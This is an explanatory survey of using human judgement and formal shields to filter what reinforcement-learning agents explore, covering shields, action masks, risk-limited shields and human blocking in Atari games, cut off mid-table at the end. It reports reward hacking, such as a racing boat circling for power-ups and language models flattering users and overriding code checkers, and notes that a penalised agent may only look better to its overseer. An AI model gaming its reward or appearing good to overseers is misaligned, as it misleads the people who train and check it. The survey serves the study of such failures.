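# Human preferences as a filter on what an agent explores

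## Judging what an agent tries and judging what it achieves

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a video game, a warehouse, a conversation), receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to raise the score. The score rarely captures everything people care about, so they often want their own judgement to count as well. They can judge what the agent achieves and train it to earn better judgements. Or they can leave the scoring unchanged and use their judgement to filter the agent's exploration, limiting what it tries, builds on or learns from along the way.

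### Reward, exploration and reward hacking

At each step the agent takes an action. The rule by which it chooses an action in each situation is its policy, usually written π. After the action comes a new situation and a reward, which is the number that training pushes the agent to increase. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard aim: find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over a whole run,

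$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the agent takes there. The formula has an expectation in it because both the environment and the policy can involve chance.

An agent has to discover which actions earn the most reward through exploration, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. If it never tries a strategy, it cannot learn to prefer it, however good the strategy is.

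An agent learns whatever raises its reward, whether or not its designer wants that behavior. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as getting high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists recent cases from the training of leading language models, including flattering users and overriding the programs that check a model's code.

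Skalse and colleagues also defined the idea exactly. A pair of reward functions, the true one and the proxy that the agent trains on in its place, is hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though cleaning the kitchen still earns no proxy reward.

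That second case is fragile. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one rates all policies equally or the two rank all policies identically. Keeping only the policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies does help, because for any true reward and any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, some informative but imperfect proxy is safe to increase. They conclude that anyone who optimises a reward must, in practice, limit the set of possible policies or limit the optimisation to prevent reward hacking.

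This theorem is the best theoretical reason for taking filters seriously, but it guarantees only that a safe proxy exists for the shortened list. It doesn't guarantee that the designer's actual proxy is that one, or that human judgement will shorten the list in a useful way. Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of hackability is very strict, because one reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never come near either policy.

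### The same judgement as a score and as a filter

Write H(π) for the judgement that an overseer, meaning a person or a model standing in for one, makes of a policy. Used as a score, H is the thing that training maximises:

$$\pi_{\text{score}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} H(\pi)$$

Here Π is the set of all policies open to the agent. Used as a filter, H only marks out a smaller set of allowed policies, $\Pi_H$, and training looks for the highest task reward inside it:

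$$\pi_{\text{filter}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_H} R(\pi)$$

The classic score comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots, and in the main experiments they saw no task reward at all. Instead, contractors watched pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. A neural network then learned a reward function $\hat{r}$ that would explain those choices, on the assumption that

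$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\hat{r}(1)}}{e^{\hat{r}(1)} + e^{\hat{r}(2)}}$$

where $\hat{r}(1)$ and $\hat{r}(2)$ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. If the first clip totals 2 and the second totals 1, the model expects people to prefer the first about 73% of the time. The agent trained to maximise the predicted reward while new comparisons kept coming in. The steady supply mattered, because it stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward function. That risk comes with any score: the agent is under pressure to find whatever the overseer, or the model of the overseer, rates too highly.

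Comparisons of the same kind can also be used to filter what an agent explores. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) asked people which of two situations a robot had reached was closer to the goal, and fitted a model to the answers with the same formula. But the model's output only influenced which situation the robot returned to before exploring further. The robot learned how to reach places from its own record of where it had been, without using the human answers. Torne and colleagues point out that a reward function both determines which behaviour is best and guides exploration, and that these two jobs can be separated. Whether human input acts as a score or a filter therefore depends on how the system uses it, not on whether it comes as clicks, comparisons or ratings.

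By this test, a penalty counts as a score, because the agent still trains on the total. If a designer subtracts points whenever the overseer dislikes something, the agent gains by avoiding that dislike, whether it behaves better or just looks better to the overseer.

Others have drawn similar distinctions. According to *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), a 2015 survey by García and Fernández divided safe reinforcement learning into methods that change what counts as optimal and methods that change how the agent explores. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) contrasts reward shaping, which treats human feedback as reward or value, with policy shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes methods that add to or replace the reward from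 guidance used alongside it.

### Where a filter acts and how strict it is

A filter can act on what the agent tries. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes shields that can remove unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses. This is useful when trying an unsafe action could be dangerous, as it would be for a car, but nobody finds out what the blocked action would have led to.

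A filter can act on what the agent builds on next. After the agent has reached several situations or produced several candidates, people choose which ones it continues from, as in the work of Torne and colleagues. People can still inspect the ones they rejected, since the agent did reach or produce them, but the agent is less likely to develop them further.

A filter can also act on what the agent learns from. After the agent completes an attempt, the designers decide whether it may change the policy. In the version Wong and colleagues call screening, they drop an attempt from training if a monitor, an automatic classifier that looks for suspect behaviour, flags it. Step-by-step approval, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, also restricts learning to plans that make sense to the overseer. But the approval enters training as a reward, so the method is partly a filter and partly a score.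 Filters at this point don't stop harmful actions during training, but they leave a complete attempt to inspect.

Filters also differ in strictness. A hard filter rules options out completely. A soft filter makes them less likely and leaves them possible.

The cost of a hard filter has a simple form. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy, the value its designers would give it if they understood everything it does. The filter's cost is then

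$$\text{cost} = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi_H} V(\pi)$$

or the best value among all policies minus the best value among the allowed ones. It is zero whenever the filter allows the best policy, no matter how many others it removes. A filter can block almost everything for free, and another can block a single policy at great expense. Unfortunately nobody can compute this number for a realistic task, since it depends on the value of policies that no one has tried. Experimenters can only compare filtered training with unfiltered training and see what each one found.

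A rule that constrains every attempt need not prevent an agent from learning the best path, though. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, shows this with an agent moving on a four-by-four grid. If a rule forbids two right moves in a row, the agent may be unable to move right from a square on one visit, but it can reach that square by another route later and try the move then. It can therefore eventually try every move at every square. If the rule instead permits a right move only immediately after two moves up, the agent can never move right in the lower two rows, so it will not learn the best path if that path starts with a right move there. Chen notes that most earlier methods forbid an action in a given situation throughout training, which carries the same risk.

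With a soft filter, the best policy stays reachable, so the formula gives zero, but learning can take longer. In the method of Torne and colleagues, wrong or missing feedback slows exploration, but the learning procedure still converges on the optimal solution. A soft filter also delays bad strategies without excluding them.

### Five plans

Suppose an agent can choose among five plans. Each plan has a true value, a task reward that is visible during training, and an approval rating between 0 and 1 from an overseer.

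| Plan | True value | Task reward | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 5 | 0.9 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0.2 |
| C | -10 | 12 | 0.1 |
| D | -2 | 6 | 0.8 |
| E | -5 | 1 | 0.99 |

Maximising task reward picks C, which is reward hacking. Maximising approval picks E, which looks very good to the overseer but earns almost no task reward and is harmful, with a true value of -5. A hard filter that allows only plans with approval above 0.5 leaves A, D and E, and maximising reward among those picks D.

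The filter removed the disaster, but it also wrongly blocked B, the best plan, presumably because B looked odd. It wrongly passed D, which is bad but looks fine, and E, which earns so little reward that training doesn't favor it. By the formula, the loss from the filter is 4, because the best allowed plan, A, has a true value of 5 and B has 9. But the agent chooses D, which is 11 below B. The other 7 points are lost because the task reward ranks D above A, which the filter did not correct.

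An experimenter who could see only the task reward would report that the filter cut performance in half, from 12 to 6, even though the true value rose from -10 to -2. Measured reward can drop under a filter because the agent has lost ability or because it cheats less, and the experimenter can't distinguish these from the reward alone.

Moving the threshold changes the answer in a way that is hard to guess in advance:

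| Plans allowed if approval is above | Plan chosen | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | C | -10 |
| 0.15 | B | 9 |
| 0.5 | D | -2 |
| 0.85 | A | 5 |
| 0.95 | E | -5 |

A stricter filter is sometimes better and sometimes worse. At 0.85 only A and E remain, and the task reward and the true value rank those two plans the same way, so the reward and the value form an unhackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. At 0.15 the reward still misranks A and D, but B beats both, so the mistake does no harm.

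A soft filter on the same plans protects the agent only while it has made few attempts. With this filter, the agent tries plans at random, in proportion to their approval, and keeps the one that earned the most reward. Plan C comes up in about 3% of attempts, so the agent has about a 29% chance of finding it within ten attempts and about a 97% chance within a hundred. Once the agent finds C, it keeps it for good.

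These numbers illustrate what can happen and don't show that filters beat scores in general. If the true value of E were 5 instead of -5, maximising approval would do better than the filter at 0.5. What a filter does in practice depends on how human approval, task reward and true value are related in a particular task, which we can find out only by studying real cases.

Each of those cases raises three questions. How did the filter affect the agent's capability and the novelty of what it found? Which good strategies (Bs) could the filter have removed? Did the filter make bad or strange solutions easier to notice, or did it remove the obvious Cs and leave Ds that nobody thought to check?

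## Removing forbidden actions in advance: shields and action masks

Shields and action masks are hard filters that remove forbidden actions from an agent's options before it chooses. Shields come from formal verification, the part of computer science that proves that systems obey their specifications, and they mostly enforce safety rules. Action masks come from work on game-playing agents, where most conceivable moves are illegal at any given moment and an agent that has to try them all learns very slowly. The two work almost identically inside the agent, but a shield can remove an action worth taking, which a mask based on the rules of a game usually can't.

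### From a written rule to a list of safe actions

To obey a rule such as "never drive off the cliff", a car has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, as Alshiekh and colleagues point out. The rule doesn't specify which actions are dangerous now, so a shield has to plan ahead, using two inputs. The first is the safety rule, which the designers write in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold at every step or for some time after an event. The second is an abstraction, a rough model of the environment that has finitely many situations and lists what might follow each action. The abstraction doesn't need probabilities or rewards, and it can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule.

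A program combines the two into a game. At each step one player, standing for the environment, picks what happens next from everything the model permits, and the other player picks the agent's action. The second player loses as soon as play violates the rule. The program then finds the winning region W, which is the set of positions from which the second player can keep to the rule forever, no matter what the first player does. In position $g$, after the observation $\ell$, the shield allows the actions

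$$\{a : \delta(g, \ell, a) \in W\}$$

where $\delta(g, \ell, a)$ is the position that follows. The program does all of this before training starts.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the running example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and while the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also hold each setting for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy, and it doesn't know in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

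Suppose the agent tries to open the valve at 93 litres. In the worst case, 2 litres a second flow in for three seconds and nothing flows out, which brings the level to 99. Starting from 94 litres, the same inflow would bring it to 100, and the rule requires the level to stay below 100. So the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. There is also a lower limit, because once the valve closes it must stay closed for three seconds, and up to 3 litres can drain away in that time. The shield therefore keeps filling a nearly empty tank until it holds 4 litres. The game has 602 positions, and the agent's side can win from most of them.

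Opening the valve at 95 litres would often be harmless, since someone might be drawing hot water at that moment. The shield blocks it anyway, because the model also allows for the possibility that no one is.

### Listing safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at each step. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces unsafe choices with safe ones. It works even on an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

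When a shield replaces an action, though, the designers must decide what the agent should learn about the action it originally chose. Suppose the agent chose to open the valve at 95 litres and the shield kept it closed. The environment then returns a reward for a closed valve. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. The designers can attach a penalty to the blocked choice, which makes the shield's decision a score as well as a filter. Or they can give the blocked choice the reward that the substitute earned. The agent then learns that choosing "open" at 95 litres works well, which is true only as long as the shield keeps replacing it with "closed".

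Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. If the agent received the substitute's reward, the best policy it found may include unsafe choices, because those choices never had unsafe results. Penalties give the agent a reason to avoid unsafe choices, but they don't guarantee that it learns to avoid all of them.

A replacing shield receives every unsafe choice the agent makes, so designers can also log those choices to see which unsafe actions the agent tends to pick. With a listing shield, there are no unsafe choices to log, because the agent picks only from safe actions.

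### What minimal interference promises

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if the environment's player could then force a violation using moves that the model permits. Those moves might all have some chance of happening in an environment that fits the model and the events so far. Taking the blocked action there would risk a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The designers can't rule out such an environment from the model alone, so any shield that guarantees safety in every environment fitting the model must also block the action.

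The guarantee therefore holds only relative to the model. Suppose the real inflow to the tank never exceeds 1.5 litres a second. Opening the valve at 95 litres then brings the level to 99.5 at most, but a shield that assumes 2 litres a second still forbids it. The shield blocks a safe action even though it is minimally interfering in the sense used in the proof. If the real inflow can reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102, and the shield allows this action even though the tank can overflow. The game counts any event outside the model as a win for the agent's side, so the safety guarantee doesn't cover such cases.

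The shield and the environment together behave like one ordinary environment. A learning algorithm that reliably finds the best policy in ordinary environments will therefore find the best policy the shield permits, as long as the agent can observe the shield's internal state where that matters. Whether that policy is also the best overall depends on the errors in the shield's model of the environment. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that shields for large environments have relied on coarse models, and that such shields can keep the agent from exploring properly and finding its best policy.

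### Shields in five small tasks

Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari submarine game Seaquest and the water tank.

| Task | What the shield prevents | Result compared with unshielded training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | Crashing; staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | No violations, faster learning |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | Crashing into walls or a moving opponent | No violations, but only one variant found the best path |
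| Car driving around a block | Hitting a wall | No crashes and faster learning; the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
| Seaquest | Running out of oxygen; surfacing without divers while oxygen is sufficient | Same performance, no violations |
| Water tank | Overflowing, running dry, switching the valve too soon | Same optimal policy, reached much sooner |

On these tasks, the shields did not reduce final performance, and they often saved time. Part of the time saved in the grid worlds came from the robot updating its estimates for at least two actions at once whenever it proposed an unsafe action.

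However, the tasks suited shields. The models of both grids were exact. In the grids and the driving task, the reward already penalised violations, so the shield removed actions that the agent had reason to avoid. These results show that a shield doesn't have to hurt performance, but they give little evidence about what happens when the rule forbids something that the reward favours.

On the 15×9 grid, the robot could propose either a single action or a ranking of three, from which the shield executed the highest-ranked safe one. The robot found the best path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrected ones. The other variants settled on a worse path. Every variant enforced the same rule and left the best path open, so the formula for a filter's cost gives zero, and the agent lost performance because of the way it learned from corrections. Alshiekh and colleagues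 don't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that a shield that receives a single unsafe proposal substitutes an arbitrary safe action, whereas with a ranking of three it can often use the robot's second choice.

### The arithmetic of an action mask

Most current agents choose actions with a neural network that outputs one number per action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $l_i$ into probabilities:

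$$\pi(a_i) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions, $a_0$ to $a_3$, whose logits are all 1, so each has a probability of 0.25. If $a_2$ is forbidden, the mask replaces its logit with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax. The probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33, and the agent samples from these. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) provides shields as action masks. Its software computes which actions are safe and passes the training algorithm a list of yes-or-no entries.

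The mask also changes what the agent learns. Suppose the agent picks $a_0$ and earns a return of 1. Training now moves the logits along the policy gradient, the direction that most increases expected reward. For the chosen action the entry is one minus its probability, and for each other action it is minus that action's probability:

| | $a_0$ (chosen) | $a_1$ | $a_2$ (forbidden) | $a_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
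| Without the mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With the mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Huang and Ontañón prove that this is still a proper gradient, even though something outside the network interfered with the choice. For each logit, the mask either leaves the number unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The masked policy is therefore differentiable too, and the policy gradient theorem applies to it. This means that training improves the masked policy, which is the one the agent follows.

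The zero under $a_2$ means that the agent learns nothing about the forbidden action. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), which applies masks to factory scheduling, notes that training lowers the score of an allowed action that turned out badly but leaves a forbidden action's score unchanged. If someone later lifts the mask, the agent may therefore rate the forbidden action above options it has tried with poor results.

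### The same rule as a mask and as a penalty

Huang and Ontañón also directly compared using a rule as a filter with using the same rule as a score. Their agents played μRTS, a simplified strategy game, in which they had to harvest resources and carry them back to base. At each step the agent picks a square on the map to command the unit there, but usually only two squares hold a unit that can take orders. A random pick is therefore valid one time in eight on a 4×4 map and about one time in 288 on a 24×24 map.

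Some agents trained with a mask that removed invalid units. Others could try any action and received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid one. The task counts as solved at a return of 40, and the figures are averages over four training runs.

| Map | Mask | Best of the four penalties | Trained with the mask, tested without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
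| 16×16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

On the three larger maps, the agents without a mask learned almost nothing. They needed between 0.4% and 3.4% of training to find their first reward, whereas the masked agents needed less than 0.1%. In most settings the penalties taught the agents to avoid invalid units, but the agents harvested hardly anything. The largest penalty failed even on the smallest map, where it seems to have discouraged exploration altogether.

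The most inventive behaviour came from a faulty version of the mask, in which the agent sampled from the masked probabilities but updated its network as if there had been no mask. On the smallest map, this agent learned to cross to the other side and harvest additional resources there, and it averaged 59.6. But its policy changed abruptly between updates, and on the largest map it took 49% of training to converge, while the agent with the correct mask solved the task in 18%. Four runs are too few to show whether updating without the mask helped the agent discover more.

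### How unmasked training loses actions the agent will need

Unmasked agents do badly partly because they waste attempts, but *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identified a less obvious reason. Consider an agent in a corridor with a staircase at the far end. The action "descend" is useless in the corridor, so whenever the agent tries it there, training lowers its probability. Because the agent uses one network for all situations, and that network represents the staircase much as it represents the corridor, the probability of descending also falls at the staircase before the agent has ever been there.

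Zabounidis and colleagues proved a bound on this effect. Take an action $a$ that is useless everywhere the agent has been but valid at a new situation $s^*$, and let all $n$ actions start out equally likely. After $T$ training updates,

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

where $K_T$ adds up the effect of all the updates so far. An update contributes more if the agent tries the action often, if the action is much worse than the agent's average choice, and if the network represents the old situations and the new one similarly. With 43 actions, a total of 5.5 is enough to bring the probability from about 0.023 to below 0.0001. The theorem assumes a fixed representation, which real networks don't have, so Zabounidis and colleagues also measured the effect.

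The experiments used Craftax, a survival and dungeon game with 43 actions. Without a mask, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. It recovered only when the agent happened to reach staircases often enough to relearn the action. With a mask, the probability stayed between roughly 0.5 and 1. The final scores were closer. With the largest of three network designs, masked agents averaged 45.6 and unmasked agents 43.9, so going without a mask mainly slowed learning.

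Because the mask removed "descend" where it was useless, the action was still available where it was essential. The result also suggests a risk in expressing human disapproval as a penalty. The argument depends on the action being worse wherever the agent has been, and an overseer's penalty can make it worse just as the game can. An agent penalized for an action in familiar situations should also become less likely to try it in new situations where the overseer would have approved. Zabounidis and colleagues didn't test this with human penalties, but the mathematics is the same.

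### Taking the filter away

An agent that behaves well behind a filter may not have learned the rule. Könighofer and colleagues tested a shield in a two-player version of the game Snake, where each snake must collect its own apples without colliding. While the snake moved along a corridor, the shield computed the risk of each possible turn at the next crossing, looking 15 steps ahead. With the shield still in place, a simple agent won 96 of 100 games, while an agent trained and tested without a shield won 54. This comparison overstates the shield's benefit, because the agent's only input was the distance to the next apple, so without the shield it could hardly have learned to avoid the other snake.

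Könighofer and colleagues then trained more capable agents and tested how safe the final policies were without a shield. In most experiments, agents trained with a shield behaved less safely than agents trained without one, even when the shield gave a negative reward for each blocked action. The shielded agents had performed better during training in every case, so the training results alone would not have revealed the problem.

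The evidence from masks is mixed. In the μRTS experiment, agents lost between a sixth and well over half of their return without the mask, though on the larger maps they still did far better than agents trained with penalties. In Craftax, the return of Zabounidis and colleagues' agents fell from 45.6 to −0.9. The difference may be due to how much each mask covered. The μRTS mask covered only the choice of units, so the agent still had to learn which directions and other details made a command valid. The Craftax mask removed every invalid action, so the network did not need to learn which actions were valid.

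Zabounidis and colleagues' remedy was to train the same network to predict which actions are valid, in addition to choosing among them. When these predictions replaced the true mask, the agent scored 43.2. People can also compare the predictions with the real rules before using the agent, and correct particular mistakes.

### Masks that encode rules and masks that encode preferences

In Dota 2, a team strategy game, an agent has 1,837,080 actions, most of which are impossible at any given moment. Huang and Ontañón give the example of buying an item without enough gold. If the game ignores such an action, choosing it has the same effect as waiting, so masking it can't rule out a good strategy as long as the agent has another way to wait.

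A mask that encodes a preference offers no such assurance. The water tank's valve can physically switch every second, and rapid switching might save energy, but the owner gives up that possibility to spare the valve. This is a reasonable trade if the owner knows about it, but many restrictions are based on a guess that an action will be useless. Huang and Ontañón mention that a research version of Minecraft leaves out "sneak" for this reason. If sneaking had a clever use, no agent trained there could find it. They add that removing actions this way can be hard to tune and sometimes makes a task harder to solve.

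The two kinds of mask are easy to confuse because one mask can contain both. Zabounidis and colleagues count an action as invalid if its preconditions don't hold, such as crafting without materials, or if it leads to catastrophe, such as walking into lava. Crafting without materials can never help the agent, whereas the ban on lava is a judgement about consequences, although an uncontroversial one here. The impressive results for masks in games come mostly from removing impossible actions, so they are weak evidence that removing actions people dislike is equally harmless.

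### Accepting some risk

When actions have random outcomes, a rule that tolerates no risk can block nearly every action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measured this on small simulated tasks. In one, an agent crosses a corridor with slippery cells and a pit. An agent that only maximizes reward falls into the pit 12.5% of the time, so if its designers accept a 20% risk, a filter doesn't need to block any of its actions. But the classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, which blocks any action that could lead to the pit, allowed only 2% of this agent's choices.

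Heck and colleagues built shields that allow some risk but provably keep it within a stated limit. The table shows what share of a reward-seeking agent's choices each shield allowed in the corridor and in a drone delivery task.

| Task | Accepted risk | Classical shield | Risk-limited shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Corridor | 10% | 2.0% | 20.2% |
| Corridor | 20% | 2.0% | 96.8% |
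| Drone | 1% | 20.7% | 21.8% |
| Drone | 5% | 20.7% | 25.9% |
| Drone | 20% | 20.7% | 65.6% |

The agent's freedom grows unevenly as the accepted risk rises. In the corridor, raising the risk from 5% to 10% frees up some choices, and raising it from 10% to 20% frees up nearly all of them. The share of allowed choices is only a proxy for how much the filter hinders the agent.

The classical guarantee of minimal interference doesn't hold when some risk is allowed. Heck and colleagues proved that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. In essence, their example places an agent in one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe door and a door to certain disaster, and the designers accept a 50% risk. A policy that takes the bad door in only one room is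 therefore acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both is not. When the agent reaches for the bad door in the first room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second. If the shield blocks the door, it interferes with the acceptable policy of taking the bad door only in the first room. If it allows the door here and, by the same reasoning, in the second room, it permits a policy that always ends in disaster.

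A safe shield therefore has to allow some risks and block others, and the selection can be arbitrary. Heck and colleagues build their shield from the agent's own behaviour, adding each of the agent's choices if the total risk stays within the limit. The result depends on the order in which choices are added, so a useless risk that arrives early can use up the risk allowance needed for a valuable one later.

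*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dilemma by requiring more information from the agent. With each action, the agent must also declare how it divides its remaining risk allowance among the situations that might come next. In the example, an agent with an allowance of 0.5 can assign 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, because the average is still 0.5. It may then use the bad door in the first room but not in the second. Under some technical assumptions, the policies that can get through the shield are exactly those that are safe according to the model.

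### When nobody knows the probabilities

Designing a shield that limits risk requires the probability of accidents, which people can only estimate from data in most tasks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared two ways of doing so on three simulated tasks. They built one shield by treating the best estimate of each probability as exact. For the other, they computed a range for each probability, with 95% confidence that all the ranges were correct, and used the worst value in each. With small and moderate amounts of data, the first shield often earned high reward but frequently broke the safety limit, while the second kept to the limit but earned less. As the data grew to as many as 20,000 samples per situation and action, the second shield's reward approached that of a shield built from the true probabilities. With very little data, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could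 meet the limit. Each configuration was tested for only 15 episodes, so the evidence for the second shield's safety comes mostly from the mathematical proof.

Here, uncertainty about risk makes the filter stricter, and the agent can reduce that uncertainty only by acting. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can keep the agent from learning. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the agent gathers no more data about it, and the action stays blocked even if its true risk is 12%. An optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows the action, but this leads to accidents if the true risk is 28%. Brorholt and colleagues update the shield as the agent learns, which helps only if the shield initially allows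 enough actions for the agent to learn from.

Strict limits need not reduce reward much when the agent can take a detour. In a test by Pranger and Könighofer, an agent had to reach a goal across slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping in the direction of each tile's tilt. They tried risk limits of 1% and 0.1%, which forced the agent to keep its distance from the lava. Under both limits, it earned high reward early in training, with few accidents. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. On a narrower path, the same limits might have kept the agent from reaching the goal.

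### How far shields scale

The largest task that Heck and colleagues shielded had about 87,000 situations, far fewer than a modern video game has. Pranger and Könighofer state that their software still lists every situation and so works only for small environments. Computing the shield during play helps. In Snake, Könighofer and colleagues could look 17 steps ahead in under a second, whereas a comparable precomputed shield had taken about six hours to look 10 steps ahead. But the computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps, and an agent whose shield looks only a few steps ahead can still reach a situation where every action is dangerous.

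Even with faster computers, someone still has to write down the rule and model the part of the world it concerns. Pranger and Könighofer say this can take considerable effort and expertise, even for simulated environments. Alshiekh and colleagues call it the main downside of their method and consider it unavoidable, since without some model there is no way to know which actions are unsafe. A person who recognises danger on sight may be able to supply that knowledge by blocking actions directly, without writing a rule.

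## A person who blocks actions: the Atari experiments

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of direct blocking on three Atari games. A person watched an agent play for about 4.5 hours and blocked its worst actions, then a classifier trained on those decisions took over the blocking. Other agents received penalties for the same actions, but nothing blocked those actions after the early training.

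### How the blocking worked

At every step the agent proposed an action. If the overseer considered it catastrophic, the overseer sent a safe action to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of its usual reward. Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the overseer would not accept it under any circumstances, even from a beginner, so the overseer let moves through if they were merely poor.

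Nothing that happens in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so the researchers chose one for each game.

| Game | Catastrophe | What the classifier did instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Moved the paddle up |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | Made the same move without the shot |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Made the agent choose again |

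In each case the agent could still avoid the catastrophe at the last moment, so the overseer only had to recognise imminent danger and didn't need any skill at the game. Many failures can't be avoided that late. A player who loses a point in Pong may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of driving. A slow car can brake just before an obstacle, but the overseer of a fast car has to recognise the danger much sooner.

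Two of the researchers watched the agent play, with the game slowed down so that they could react. They then trained a neural network to predict, from the screen image and the proposed action, whether a person would block the action. The system blocked any action that the network scored above a threshold. They started with a very low threshold, which blocked many harmless actions, and raised it until the agent could learn the game. The filter therefore tended to block good actions in order to let fewer catastrophes through. The network then filtered the agent's actions at full game speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

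### A block with a penalty against a penalty alone

The comparison agents also started out with a person blocking catastrophes. After that, only the penalty discouraged them from causing one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in a whole game, so causing a catastrophe could never gain an agent more reward than it lost. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1, which made the penalty much weaker.

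The blocked agents also received penalties, so the experiment measures what blocking adds to a penalty. It doesn't show how agents would have done with blocking alone.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The blocked agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. The agents that received only penalties caused far fewer catastrophes than the agents without oversight, but their rate didn't seem to be heading for zero in any of the games.

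Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that blocking slowed learning, even though it makes the game behave strangely, with the paddle going up when the agent presses "down". The blocked agents improved faster than the penalised ones and earned much more reward. In Road Runner, part of that gap may come from the penalties themselves, since the penalised agents sometimes got stuck in a policy of dying quickly and collected huge negative rewards.

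### Why the penalised agents relapsed

In Pong, the penalised agent learned to stay out of the forbidden zone but still went back in occasionally. One possible reason is that the agent picks its actions at random according to its policy's probabilities, so it will sometimes pick even a very unlikely one. Another is that the agent forgets, because once it avoids the zone it stops collecting examples of what happens there, and further training on other situations can overwrite what it learned about the zone.

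To separate the two, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked agent still attempted a catastrophe. They varied whether the agent chose at random or always took its top-rated action. They also varied the learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the network, including a rate of zero, at which the network does not change.

| How the agent chose | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per game |
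| --- | --- | --- |
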